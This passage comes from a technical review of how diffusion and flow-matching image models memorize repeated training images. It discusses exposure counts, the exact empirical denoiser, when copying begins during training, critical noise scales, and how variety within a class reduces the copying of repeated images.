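At ten repeats, the results match what guessing would produce. At 100 repeats, the 30 correct guesses at the loosest tolerance are more than chance would usually produce, but the excess disappears at a tolerance of 0.05. The two groups with the most repeats have only ten images each, which is too few to establish much, since chance alone would produce four or more correct guesses out of ten about one time in ten.

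The run shows that the apparent threshold can change greatly with the definition of memorization, but not that 2,000 repeats are harmless. *SolidMark* warns that its test can miss weak memorization and may work poorly when there are many exact duplicates, and recommends using it alongside other measures. A model might also reproduce a picture well and still get the shade of its border wrong.

A smaller fine-tuning experiment in *SolidMark* gives weak evidence that extra copies improve a model's memory at very low counts. The share of images counted as memorized at the tightest tolerance rose from 10% at two occurrences to 36% at five. But every copy had its own shade, and the researchers made ten attempts per image and accepted a match with any of the shades. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would give about 18% at two occurrences and 39% at five. Attempts by the same model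 on the same picture are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance rate is probably lower, but it still rises with the number of copies.

### Copies, exposures and share of the data

A repetition count describes the training set, but what the network learns also depends on how long it trains. The number of times the training program presents an image to the network is its number of exposures. For an image with $m$ occurrences among $R$ rows, trained for $S$ steps with $B$ images per step,

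$$\text{exposures}=m\times\frac{SB}{R}=\frac{m}{R}\times SB .$$

The fraction $SB/R$ is the number of passes over the data, and $m/R$ is the image's share of the rows.

The second experiment of López Amado and colleagues ran for 15,000 steps of 128 images each, or 1.92 million presentations. With 11,512 rows, that is about 166.8 passes through the data. An image that occurred eight times in the data was shown about 1,334 times during training, and one that occurred four times was shown about 667 times. These are averages, and Yin and colleagues note that the actual number can differ slightly, for example when the program drops an incomplete batch at the end of each pass.

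Copying may depend only on the number of exposures per image. López Amado and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on CIFAR-10 subsets without repeats, and the results fit this idea quite well. With 500 images and 3,840 exposures each, more than half of the outputs were copies. With 2,000 images and 960 exposures each, only 4 of 50,000 outputs were copies. With 10,000 images and 192 exposures each, there were none. Together with the result for eight occurrences, this suggests that this network starts copying at somewhere around 1,000 exposures.

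But these runs can't separate the effect of the number of exposures from the effect of an image's share of the training data, because every run had 1.92 million presentations in total. An image with 1,000 exposures therefore always made up 0.05% of the training. Separating the two effects requires varying the length of training as well.

A longer run shows that exposures alone are not enough to cause copying. López Amado and colleagues used a public CIFAR-10 model as a comparison. It had no deliberate repeats, and each of its 50,000 training images had about 1,280 exposures, almost the same as the 1,334 for images with eight occurrences. Yet up to 300,000 outputs contained no more copies of its training images than of images it had never trained on. The public model also has about twice as many parameters, which would normally make memorization easier. The clearest remaining difference is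 that each of its images made up 0.002% of the training rows, compared with 0.069% for an image with eight occurrences.

Ma and colleagues' portrait experiments allow a closer comparison because they include longer training without repeats. The table is based on the assumptions that "duplicated 5 times" means five occurrences in total and that the runs with repeats kept the default 943 passes.

| CelebA-HQ training set | Exposures per image | Share of rows per image | Images copied |
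|---|---|---|---|
| 250 images, default training | 943 | 0.40% | 0 |
| 250 images, four times longer | 3,772 | 0.40% | 181 |
| 2,500 images, four times longer | 3,772 | 0.04% | 3 |
| 2,500 images, 250 of them repeated 5 times | 4,715 (repeated images) | 0.14% (repeated images) | 65 |

The middle two rows have the same number of exposures, but the model copied 181 images from the small set and only three from the large one. The difference can't be explained by generating too few outputs, because a model that had fully memorized the 2,500 portraits would return each of them about four times in 10,000 outputs.

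Copying appears to require both enough exposures and a large enough share of the data, although the comparison covers only a few models. In the first row, each image makes up 0.40% of the data, more than in any other row except the second, but the model copied nothing. The same images became extractable only after longer training.

Ma and colleagues concluded that dataset size had little influence when they kept the number of passes fixed. They compared dataset sizes at the default training length, using a score for how easily one can find starting noise that leads the model to a given image. No model had produced a copy at that length, so the comparison could not show an effect on actual copying.

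Counting exposures rather than occurrences helps reconcile the results from the two portrait collections. Five occurrences on CelebA-HQ amount to 4,715 exposures and ten on FFHQ amount to 4,460, and the extraction rates are similar, at 26% and 31%. At about 9,000 exposures, however, the extraction rate is 95% on CelebA-HQ (ten occurrences) and 62.5% on FFHQ (twenty occurrences).

An image's exposures and share don't together determine whether a model copies it. When Yin and colleagues kept both fixed for images that occurred four times, the extraction rate ranged from 100% to 6.7%, depending on how many different images the rest of the class contained.

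## Why does a model copy repeated images and not the others?

Unsurprisingly, a model copies a repeated image more often than other images, because the repeated image makes up a larger share of the training data. Why the model copies almost none of the others is harder to explain, since copying every image would minimize the training loss. The most likely explanation is that a network quickly learns what many images have in common but learns individual images slowly. Repetition helps it learn a few individual images faster, and training usually ends before it learns the rest.

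### The exact minimum of the loss

The exact empirical denoiser is the function that minimizes the training loss perfectly on a finite training set. For a noisy picture $y$ at noise strength $\sigma$, it returns a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to $y$. Every row of the training set contributes one term to this average. An image that occurs $m$ times contributes $m$ identical terms, which multiplies its weight by $m$. For distinct images $x_i$ with repetition counts $m_i$, López Amado and colleagues write

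$$D_\sigma(y)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{m_i\,e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

Since $m=e^{\ln m}$, the repetition count can move into the exponent:

$$m\,e^{-\|y-x\|^2/2\sigma^2}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|y-x\|^2-2\sigma^2\ln m}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Repeating an image $m$ times has the same effect as cutting its squared distance from the noisy picture by $2\sigma^2\ln m$. This reduction grows logarithmically with the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds only as much as going from one to 10. It is also proportional to $\sigma^2$, so the effect is large in the early, noisy steps of generation and negligible in the last ones.

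Suppose the training set contains one image $m$ times and another image once, at a distance $d$ from each other. On the line between them, at distance $s$ from the repeated image, the two weights are equal when $s^2-2\sigma^2\ln m=(d-s)^2$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s=\frac d2+\frac{\sigma^2\ln m}{d}.$$

Without repetition the boundary would be halfway between the images. Repetition moves it towards the single image by $\sigma^2\ln m/d$.

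The four-pixel images $A=(8,2,5,9)$ and $B=(2,6,1,3)$ from the earlier example are 10.2 apart. If each occurs once, the denoiser leaves their midpoint $(5,4,3,6)$ unchanged. If $A$ occurs five times, the weights at the midpoint are 5/6 for $A$ and 1/6 for $B$, and the output is about $(7,\,2.7,\,4.3,\,8)$, much closer to $A$. The boundary where the two images have equal weight shifts toward $B$ by 0.63 at $\sigma=2$ but by only 0.04 at $\sigma=0.5$. Above $\sigma\approx5.7$ the boundary is past $B$, so $A$ has more weight even when the noisy picture is exactly $B$.

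As the noise falls during generation, the boundary returns to the middle. Close to any training image, repeated or not, that image gets nearly all the weight. Generation with the exact denoiser therefore always ends at a training image, and it produces each one in proportion to its number of rows.

The factor $m$ explains why repeated images come up more often than others, but not why the others hardly come up. Here the exact denoiser no longer describes real models well. In the CIFAR-10 training set with up to 800 copies of an image, unrepeated images fill 80% of the rows, so the exact denoiser would copy them in 80% of its outputs and never produce anything new. But the trained CIFAR-10 model mostly produced new pictures when it wasn't copying a repeated image, and Jiang and Zou found no copies in their unrepeated classes.

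### New images first, copies later

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the explanations for why trained networks miss the exact minimum into three groups. The network may be too small to store the training set, the training procedure may not reach the minimum, or the architecture may favour other solutions. They consider the question largely resolved for large models. In their view, training ends before copying begins, because copying starts later with larger datasets.

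The evidence comes from Bonnaire and colleagues, who tracked a network with 4 million parameters as it trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or roughly 300,000 steps with 1,024 photographs. Samples from step 100,000 of that run are clearly new, while samples from step 1.62 million closely match training images. The same rule gives almost 10 million steps with 32,768 photographs. These figures imply that with fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before image quality had levelled off.

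In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same pattern in a far larger network, with about half a billion parameters, using training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. The network produced no copies early in training, although it evidently had room to store images. Around the onset of copying, the model trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies.

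They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity portraits and generated pictures from the same noise. Early in training, both models produced nearly identical pictures, so what they had learned by then didn't depend on which portraits they were trained on. Later the pictures diverged, and each model's outputs became more similar to its own training set. Marion and Wu confirmed in new CIFAR-10 runs that copying starts later with larger datasets, and found that it starts sooner in larger networks.

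The delay has a plausible mathematical explanation. At low noise, the exact denoiser pulls a picture towards the nearest training image, so a network that copies must learn a separate local pull around each image. Favero and colleagues analyse this process in kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide networks and whose training speed can be calculated exactly. A pattern takes longer to learn if less of the training data supports it. All the images support the general structure of the distribution, so the time to learn it doesn't grow with the dataset. Only one image, a fraction $1/P$ of a dataset with $P$ images, supports the pull around it, so the time to learn that pull is at least proportional to $P$.

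An image that fills $m$ of $R$ rows has a share of $m/R$ instead of $1/P$. The same reasoning then suggests

$$\text{onset of copying for the image}\;\propto\;\frac{R}{m}.$$

An image repeated many times in the training data would behave as if it belonged to a much smaller dataset, so the model would start copying it while still generalizing on the rest. This is an inference. Neither group's main experiments, which use data without deliberate repeats, show that copying starts earlier for repeated images. To test this directly, researchers could save a model at intervals during one training run and record when it first copies images at each repetition count.

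The available results at a single training length fit the inference well. In López Amado and colleagues' run with 11,512 rows, an image with eight copies corresponds to an unrepeated dataset of 1,439 images, and one with four copies to a dataset of 2,878. The same network, trained for equally long without repeats, copied heavily when the dataset had 500 images and almost never when it had 2,000. Those sizes correspond to about 23 and six copies in the larger run, so copying should begin between those two counts. The observed threshold was about eight copies.

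When Bonnaire and colleagues state that memorization is "not due to data repetition", they mean repeated passes over the whole dataset, so their statement does not contradict the findings on repeated images within it. To test the effect of passes, they used every training image in every step, so that after a given number of steps each image had been seen equally often, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying still began later for larger datasets. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in their portrait models, which copied far fewer images from the larger set at equal exposures.

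Favero and colleagues also report that copying begins after about the same number of steps whether each step uses a small batch or the whole dataset. A larger batch includes each image more often per step, but on average the image makes up the same share of the batch. If this result holds generally, an image's average share of the batch multiplied by the number of steps should predict copying better than the number of times the model has seen the image.

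Limited capacity offers a different explanation. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a model memorizes when storing as many samples as it has room for gives a lower training loss than learning the true distribution. In their experiments on synthetic data, models switched to memorization when they had room for about four-fifths of the training samples. The paper leaves partly repeated data to future work, but its hypothesis would imply that a network with limited room does best by storing the repeated images. In the larger CIFAR-10 experiment, storing the 64 repeated images covers 20% of the rows, while storing 64 unrepeated images covers 0.1%.

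Both explanations predict that the model will copy repeated images first. If training time is the constraint, the model will eventually copy unrepeated images too, but if capacity is the constraint, it never will. In the small-data experiments above, the model did eventually begin copying unrepeated images, which supports the time explanation. Both constraints may apply to models trained on very large datasets, and Bonnaire and colleagues themselves expect no memorization, however long training lasts, once the dataset is large enough relative to the network.

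### A network small enough to solve

Zhang and colleagues study a network simple enough to show what storing a repeated image could look like inside it. The network has two layers and computes

$$f(y)=W_2\,[W_1^{\top}y]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron and acts as a pattern. The neuron measures how well the input matches its pattern, stays at zero if the match is negative, and otherwise adds a multiple of the corresponding column of $W_2$ to the output. The network learns to remove noise of one fixed strength $\sigma$. The loss also includes weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

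Their theorem shows that if the training images form tight clusters pointing in clearly different directions, the loss has a local minimum at which each cluster has its own group of neurons. The neurons for a varied cluster hold its principal components, the few patterns that together best describe its images. These neurons can reconstruct a new image from the cluster about as well as they reconstruct a training image. A cluster of identical copies has only one such pattern, the image itself, so a single neuron stores it. A network trained on both kinds of cluster therefore memorizes the repeated images and generalizes on the others. Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on data with duplicates and found both arrangements in its weights.

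The theorem also leads to a minimum repetition count. In the general solution, the network reproduces each pattern with strength

$$\alpha=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\Lambda-n\lambda}{\Lambda+n_k\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of rows in the training set, $n_k$ is the number in the cluster, and $\Lambda$ measures how much of the cluster lies along the pattern. For $m$ copies of an image $x$, $n_k=m$ and $\Lambda=m\|x\|^2$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $m$ gives

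$$\alpha=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\|x\|^2-n\lambda/m}{\|x\|^2+\sigma^2}\right).$$

The network stores the image only if

$$m>\frac{n\lambda}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Storing an image requires the same weights however often the image appears in the training data, but storing it reduces the loss more with each copy. Below a certain number of copies, the penalty on the weights outweighs that reduction, so the model does not store the image.

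As an example, take $n=10{,}000$ rows, $\lambda=0.05$, $\|x\|^2=100$ and $\sigma^2=25$. The threshold is $10{,}000\times0.05/100=5$ copies.

| Copies of the image | Strength of storage $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.79 |

The strength rises steeply just above the threshold and then levels off near 0.8, its value without weight decay. If $\lambda=0$, the threshold vanishes, and the network can store even an unrepeated image that forms its own cluster. The thresholds measured in full-sized models look similar, but that doesn't mean weight decay causes them.

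Weight decay also seems to have had little effect in one of the theory's own tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on 10,000 synthetic points with $\|x\|^2$ of at least about 25. If their weight-decay setting of 0.0001 corresponds directly to $\lambda$, the threshold is at most about 0.04 copies, so even a point that appears once would pass it. The network still learned a summary of each cluster, presumably because 50 neurons can't store 10,000 separate points.

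When neurons are scarce, repeated images still have an advantage. Without weight decay, storing an image with $m$ copies lowers the loss by

$$\frac mn\cdot\frac{\|x\|^4}{\|x\|^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is proportional to $m$. A network that used its neurons where they reduced the loss most would favour images with many copies, in line with the capacity explanation. The theorem doesn't establish that training assigns neurons in this way.

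The theorem proves only that a solution of this form exists near a local minimum, and a loss can have many other local minima. Zhang and colleagues found that several optimizers and starting points led to the predicted solution on a small example, which is reassuring but doesn't settle whether the same happens on larger problems.

The requirement that clusters be separate is also strict, because the averages of any two clusters must have a negative cosine. With $M$ clusters, the cosines can't all be below $-1/(M-1)$, so with 1,000 clusters at least one pair must have a cosine of about $-0.001$ or above. The theorem's guarantee then applies only at very low noise. When the researchers trained the network on overlapping images, its neurons learned patterns from which it could rebuild the images, instead of one image each. The network also has only two layers and handles a single noise level,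 unlike an image generator, which has many layers and handles every noise level.

### Spiky activations in larger models

Researchers can check whether real models behave like the small network. If they do, an input close to a stored image should strongly activate that image's neuron and leave the others near zero, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "spiky". An input from a varied cluster should produce moderate activity in several neurons, which they call "balanced".

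This difference between copies and new images appeared in the CIFAR-10 model with repeated images, in a diffusion transformer trained on part of ImageNet, and in Stable Diffusion v1.4. In models of this size, copies activate more than one neuron, so the results match the theory only qualitatively.

Two further experiments suggest that the models handle copies differently from new images. Zhang and colleagues measured how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. Around a copy, the output could change in very few directions, and the copied image dominated them. Around a new image, the possible changes reflected the wider structure of the data. The researchers also added a fixed set of values to Stable Diffusion's internal activity to try to change the style of its pictures. As they increased these values, new images changed gradually, while copies changed little at first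 and then abruptly.

These findings support the idea that a network represents a copied image as a single item and a new one as a combination of features. They provide less evidence about repetition, because the Stable Diffusion prompts were chosen by whether they were known to trigger copying, regardless of the cause. The spikes may also be a consequence of copying rather than its cause, but they are distinctive enough to be useful in detectors, which a later section discusses.

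### How much noise a stored image withstands

López Amado and colleagues measure how strongly a network retains an individual image. They apply the denoiser to a clean image $x$ at a fixed noise setting $\sigma$, then feed the output back in and repeat this $K$ times without adding noise. The network retains the image if every output stays within a distance $r\|x\|$ of it. The critical noise scale $\sigma_c$ is the largest $\sigma$ at which the network retains the image. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used $r = 0.5$ and $K = 50$.

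For the exact empirical denoiser, the critical scale follows from the competition between weights described above. Suppose an image has a share $\theta$ of the data, and a single neighbour at distance $d$ has the rest. When the input is the image itself, the two weights are in the ratio $\theta$ to $(1-\theta)\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. They are equal at $\sigma=d/\sqrt{2\ln((1-\theta)/\theta)}$, and above this noise strength the neighbour dominates. López Amado and colleagues prove that, as the share becomes small, the critical scale approaches

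$$\sigma_c\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\theta)}} .$$

Doubling the distance to the neighbour doubles the critical scale, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only a few percent. The formula is more accurate for how the critical scale grows than for its value. The exact solution is 74% of what the formula gives for a share of one in a hundred, and 87% for a share of one in a million.

The table shows the median critical scale in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 62,616 rows. The exact denoiser is for the same training set.

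| Occurrences | Exact denoiser | Trained network | Network as a share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.99 | 0.142 | 3% |
| 8 | 5.60 | 1.036 | 19% |
| 800 | 9.91 | 1.431 | 14% |

When an image appears eight times in the training set instead of once, its critical scale rises by 12% for the exact denoiser and more than sevenfold for the trained network. The extra weight of eight copies can't account for the network's increase. The difference must come from what the network learned in training, as the timescale explanation suggests. The images themselves aren't responsible either, because their critical scales were all between 0.12 and 0.27 in a model trained without repeats.

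The critical scale for unrepeated images is almost the same as the 0.137 for images the network had never seen. When the test ran for 500 rounds instead of 50, the scale for unrepeated images fell by a factor of 165, while the scale for images with 800 occurrences stayed at 1.431. The network holds the repeated images in place indefinitely, but its output slowly drifts away from the others.

Models trained without repeats show the same gap between the exact denoiser and the trained network. López Amado and colleagues measured the same 100 images in training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew from 100 to 50,000 images, the median critical scale fell from 4.67 to 0.056 for the trained network, a factor of 83, but only from 7.84 to 4.93 for the exact denoiser.

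Above eight occurrences, further copies make little difference to the critical scale. For a fixed distance, the formula predicts that going from 8 to 800 copies multiplies it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(62{,}616/8)}{\ln(62{,}616/800)}}=\sqrt{\frac{8.97}{4.36}}\approx1.43 .$$

The measured increase was a factor of 1.38, but its close agreement with the approximate formula is partly luck. Solving the two-image model exactly gives a factor of 1.28, and the exact denoiser of the real training set gives 1.77. The groups also contain different images, and those chosen for 800 copies already had a median of 0.269 in the model trained without repeats, the top of the range for that model. The measurements support slow growth, less than a doubling for a hundredfold increase in copies, but they are too rough to confirm the formula's exact form.

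At lower counts, the network responds to repetition much more strongly than the exact denoiser does. In the experiment with 1 to 32 copies, each doubling raised the critical scale by 49% in the trained networks and by 6% for the exact denoiser. López Amado and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training that each copy adds. An image's distance from other images had an even stronger effect, so an unusual image may need fewer copies than a typical one before the network retains it.

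The critical scale measures whether a network holds an image in place, but a network can do this and still rarely generate the image. In the model trained on 2,000 unrepeated images, the critical scale was already higher for most training images than for unseen ones, yet the model hardly ever copied any of them. Generation starts from random noise and has to end up near the image before the network can hold it there. According to López Amado and colleagues, this becomes more likely as the number of copies in the training set grows. Heavy repetition can therefore keep making the image more frequent in the output even when it barely changes the critical scale.

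## Do other images of the same class protect a repeated one?

Yin and colleagues found that small flow-matching models were much less likely to copy a repeated image if its class contained many other pictures. Those pictures had to differ from one another, since extra copies of the same few gave almost no protection. Part of the effect comes from training on the other images, which undoes some of what the model has learned from the repeated one.

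### Repeats against variety

Yin and colleagues trained 75 models on CIFAR-10 images. Each class had one target image, which appeared 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 background images, which appeared once each. Within every model, each repetition count and each background size applied to two of the ten classes, so every training set had 62 target rows and 1,550 background rows. The researchers rotated the assignments between runs to test each of 30 targets under all 25 combinations. After 10,000 training steps, they generated 2,000 images per class and counted a target as extracted if at least one output copied it.

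For targets that occurred four times, the extraction rate fell from 100% with 25 other images to 6.7% (two of 30 targets) with 400. Two is few enough that both could be false matches. The targets' share of the training set and number of exposures were the same in both cases.

A statistical model fitted to all the combinations describes the trade-off between repeats and variety. If $k$ is the target's repetition count and $N$ the number of other images in its class, the chance of extraction stays the same when

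$$k\propto N^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda\approx0.66 .$$

With 16 times as many other images, a target would need about six times as many copies to be equally at risk. When Yin and colleagues measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network, $\lambda$ was 1.04 and the factor rose from six to 18. Variety reduces extraction under either measure, but the size of the effect depends on how similarity is measured.

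### Different images or just more rows?

In these 75 models, a class with 400 other images also had 16 times as many background rows as a class with 25, so the model trained on that class's label more often and the target made up a smaller share of the class. A second experiment separated the number of rows from the number of distinct images, using 150 targets per condition with various repetition counts. In two of the conditions, the background images came from other classes but carried the target's label.

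| Background in each class | Rows | Extraction rate | Outputs recognized as the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 images, once each | 25 | 86.0% | 64.9% |
| 25 images, 16 times each | 400 | 80.7% | 93.9% |
| 400 images, once each | 400 | 18.0% | 56.6% |
| 25 relabelled images, 16 times each | 400 | 82.0% | 5.8% |
| 400 relabelled images, once each | 400 | 20.0% | 8.3% |

Repeating the 25 background images lowered extraction by only 5.3 percentage points, while replacing the repeats with distinct images lowered it by another 62.7 points. Even the 5.3-point drop may not come from the background images themselves, because every model trained for 10,000 steps, and training presented each target more often when there were fewer background rows.

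The last column weakens the comparison somewhat. A classifier recognized the intended class in only 56.6% of the outputs from the model with 400 distinct images, so it had not yet learned the classes well. A model that generates poor pictures may also fail to produce good copies. After 20,000 steps, the classifier recognized the intended class in 80.0% of that model's outputs, and extraction had risen from 18.0% to 30.0%. With the 25 repeated images, extraction after 20,000 steps was 78.0%, and the classifier recognized the intended class in 94.0% of outputs.

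After twice as much training, the gap had narrowed to 48 points. Variety may delay copying rather than prevent it, much as larger datasets do in the experiments on training time, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the gap would eventually close.

The relabelled images protected the targets almost as well as real members of the class. A picture of a truck labelled "cat" can apparently help protect a repeated picture of a cat. In these models, protection seems to depend on how many different images share the target's label, whether or not they show the same kind of object.

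Gu and colleagues found something similar in diffusion models trained without added repeats. They assigned random labels to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a single label, about 10% of the outputs were copies, but with 1,000 labels (about five images each), over 90% were. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) also reports more memorization when CIFAR-10 is divided into finer classes.

### How different do the images have to be?

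Very small changes to an image don't make it a different image for this purpose. Yin and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each target with versions that differed in brightness, contrast and pixel noise. In the stronger setting, brightness and contrast varied by up to 10%, and the noise had a standard deviation of about one grey level out of 255. They then calculated how many exact copies would have given the same extraction rate.

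Each altered version counted as 0.98 to 1.00 exact copies when the detector had one reference image per target. Ten slightly altered versions of a photograph are therefore about as risky as ten identical files. These changes leave every object in the same place, so the result may not hold for cropped, flipped or resized versions. The experiment altered only the targets, so it did not test near-duplicates among the background images, which would presumably protect a target no better than exact repeats do.

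Making a fixed number of distinct images more diverse seems to do little to reduce copying. Gu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10's dog pictures and gradually replaced some of them with dogs from ImageNet, which divides dogs into 123 subclasses. The models became only slightly less prone to copying. Merger and Goldt found more copying in more varied classes, where each image has fewer close neighbours.

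*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise reports more copying from a varied set of 10,000 web images than from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at the same level of duplication. The two sets also differ in image complexity, so diversity may not be the cause. Together, these results suggest that the protection in Yin and colleagues' experiments comes from the number of distinct images, and that making the same number of images more varied could increase copying.

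### How the other images push back

To find out why variety protects a target, Yin and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had trained on the targets:

1. They trained a model for 2,500 steps without any targets.
2. They made two copies of it and trained both for another 400 steps on the same background images with the same noise. One copy also trained on ten targets, one per class.
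3. They duplicated this pair and continued training to step 6,000 with different backgrounds of 400 rows per class. The repeated background had 25 images that occurred 16 times each, and the distinct background had 400 images that occurred once each.

Let $\theta^+$ be the parameters of the copy that trained on the targets and $\theta^-$ those of the other copy. The difference

$$\delta=\theta^+-\theta^-$$

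is the change that the targets caused, including its later consequences. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters roughly the opposite way. If $g(\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the background images, the two copies receive different pushes from the same images. Yin and colleagues call the difference between the gradients the background response:

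$$q=g(\theta^+)-g(\theta^-).$$

After the researchers remove the targets, a step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the difference between the copies to

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\delta-\eta q .$$

If $q$ points broadly in the same direction as $\delta$, training on the background shrinks the difference and the model loses what it learned from the targets. The strength of this pull depends on the curvature of the background loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes along $\delta$. (The actual optimizer, AdamW, also rescales the steps and carries over momentum, so the formula is only a guide.)

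Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, and training on a target has moved it from 0 to 1. If the background loss is $\tfrac12h\theta^2$, with curvature $h$, its gradient is $h\theta$, so each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta=0.1$, 66% of the change remains after ten steps if $h=0.4$, and 43% remains if $h=0.8$.

The measurements are consistent with this explanation. At the shared starting point, the curvature along the direction in which the targets push the parameters was 0.038 for the repeated background and 0.065 for the distinct one. This may be because 400 different images constrain the network in more ways than 25 do, leaving less room to store a target without raising the loss on other images.

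Yin and colleagues then measured how much better the first copy of the model still denoised the targets than the second copy did, after subtracting any general advantage on untrained images of the same classes. By step 6,000, 35% of the initial advantage remained with the repeated background and 14% with the distinct one. The copying rates, which here count only copies of the targets, were 2.685% with the repeated background and 0.523% with the distinct one.

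In a second version of the experiment, training on the targets continued to the end, so the program presented each target 4,960 more times. The copying rates were slightly lower, at 2.520% and 0.439%, although one would expect them to be much higher. With the repeated background, the loss on the targets rose more than fourfold while the model was still training on them. The proposed mechanism doesn't explain why the additional exposures had so little effect.

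### Exchanging the response

A difference in curvature that accompanies a difference in copying doesn't establish that one causes the other. Yin and colleagues therefore exchanged the background response between the two conditions. For a model with the repeated background, they replaced the usual background gradient with

$$g_{\text{repeated}}(\theta^-)+\left[g_{\text{distinct}}(\theta^+)-g_{\text{distinct}}(\theta^-)\right].$$

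The first term is the gradient the model would receive from its own background if it had never trained on the targets. The bracket is the distinct background's response, calculated at the model's own current parameters. The researchers also made the reverse exchange. As a control, they changed the gradient by the same amount in a random direction.

| Model's own background | Training on targets | No exchange | Other background's response | Random change |
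|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Stopped | 2.685% | 1.732% | 2.408% |
| Distinct | Stopped | 0.523% | 1.622% | 0.636% |
| Repeated | Continued | 2.520% | 1.601% | 2.301% |
| Distinct | Continued | 0.439% | 1.249% | 0.482% |

The distinct background's response lowered the copying rate, and the repeated background's response raised it. The share of outputs recognized as the intended class changed by less than 0.7 points in all four exchanges, so a general loss of quality can't explain the results. The comparison of training sets is less convincing in this respect because that share differed greatly between them.

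The exchanges are good evidence that the background response helps cause the difference in copying, but they closed only between 39% and 51% of the gap between the two backgrounds. A random change also produced part of the reduction seen with the repeated background. For the exchanges made after training on the targets had stopped, subtracting the random control leaves about 31% of the gap closed in one direction and 46% in the other. The rest of the gap could come from the part of the gradient that each model kept from its own background, or from how the optimizer turns gradients into steps.

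With the targets removed, the exchanges also changed the copying rate in both directions on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, and in a different type of network. On CINIC-10, the rate fell from 2.000% to 1.318% with the repeated background and rose from 0.446% to 1.157% with the distinct one.

Yin and colleagues had earlier tried a narrower exchange, swapping only the part of the background gradient that lay along the current gradient of the target loss. This reduced copying with the repeated background, but no more consistently than a control change at right angles to it, and the reverse exchange didn't increase copying. When they repeated the narrower exchange under the newer training procedure, it worked in both directions, with about half the effect of exchanging the full response. The result therefore depends on both the training procedure and which part of the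 gradient is exchanged.

In another test, the researchers took a pair with the repeated background and added multiples of $\delta$ to the finished parameters of the copy that had never trained on the targets. The copying rate was 0.33% with no change, 1.30% with $0.5\delta$, 2.52% with $\delta$ and 3.71% with $1.5\delta$. A random change of the same size as $\delta$ gave 0.38%. The information needed to copy the targets therefore lies along $\delta$, which is also the change that the background response shrinks.

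Yin and colleagues also report that the part of the response along $\delta$ produces about 90% of the effect of a full exchange. This figure deserves less weight because the copying rates listed for the eight sets of targets rise in exactly equal steps in every condition, which would be very surprising for independent training runs. The rates listed for the main exchanges vary irregularly, as expected.

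### What this means for experiments that repeat whole classes

The repeated classes in Jiang and Zou's experiments had more copies of each image and fewer distinct images than the other classes. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that both differences increased copying. Their fitted trade-off allows a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

Suppose each image in a repeated class occurs $m$ times alongside $N_r$ other distinct images, while an image in an unrepeated class occurs once alongside $N_u$ others. In the fitted model, the lack of variety accounts for this share of the difference in the log-odds of extraction:

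$$\frac{\lambda\ln(N_u/N_r)}{\ln m+\lambda\ln(N_u/N_r)} .$$

| Experiment | $m$ | $N_r$ | $N_u$ | Share due to lack of variety, pixel distance | Share due to lack of variety, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 4 | 49 | 42% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, if 1,000 is the total number of unrepeated images | 5 | 49 | 124 | 27% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, if 1,000 is the number per class | 5 | 49 | 999 | 55% | 66% |

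Lack of variety could thus account for a quarter to two-thirds of the effect. This estimate assumes that a trade-off from flow matching also holds for diffusion models, and two of the class sizes fall outside the range that Yin and colleagues tested. If Jiang and Zou's CIFAR-10 model was unconditional, it had no labels to separate the classes, and the estimate may not apply to it. Even so, repetition may not explain the whole gap between repeated and unrepeated classes.

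López Amado and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model shows that even wide variety doesn't protect an image against heavy repetition. We also don't know how far the protection extends beyond small models with class labels. Yin and colleagues used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, training sets of a few thousand rows and a single training objective, flow matching. With ten labels, it is clear which images share the target's label, but in a text-to-image model almost every picture may have its own caption. These experiments don't show which other pictures, if any, would protect a repeated one in that case.

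## Does the rest of the training set really escape memorization?

Models trained on a few repeated images and many unrepeated ones rarely copy the unrepeated ones. But some unrepeated images are much more likely to be copied than others, and two studies from 2026 disagree about which. A network can also retain an image that it almost never generates, and training images can influence an output that doesn't count as a copy.

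### Isolated images

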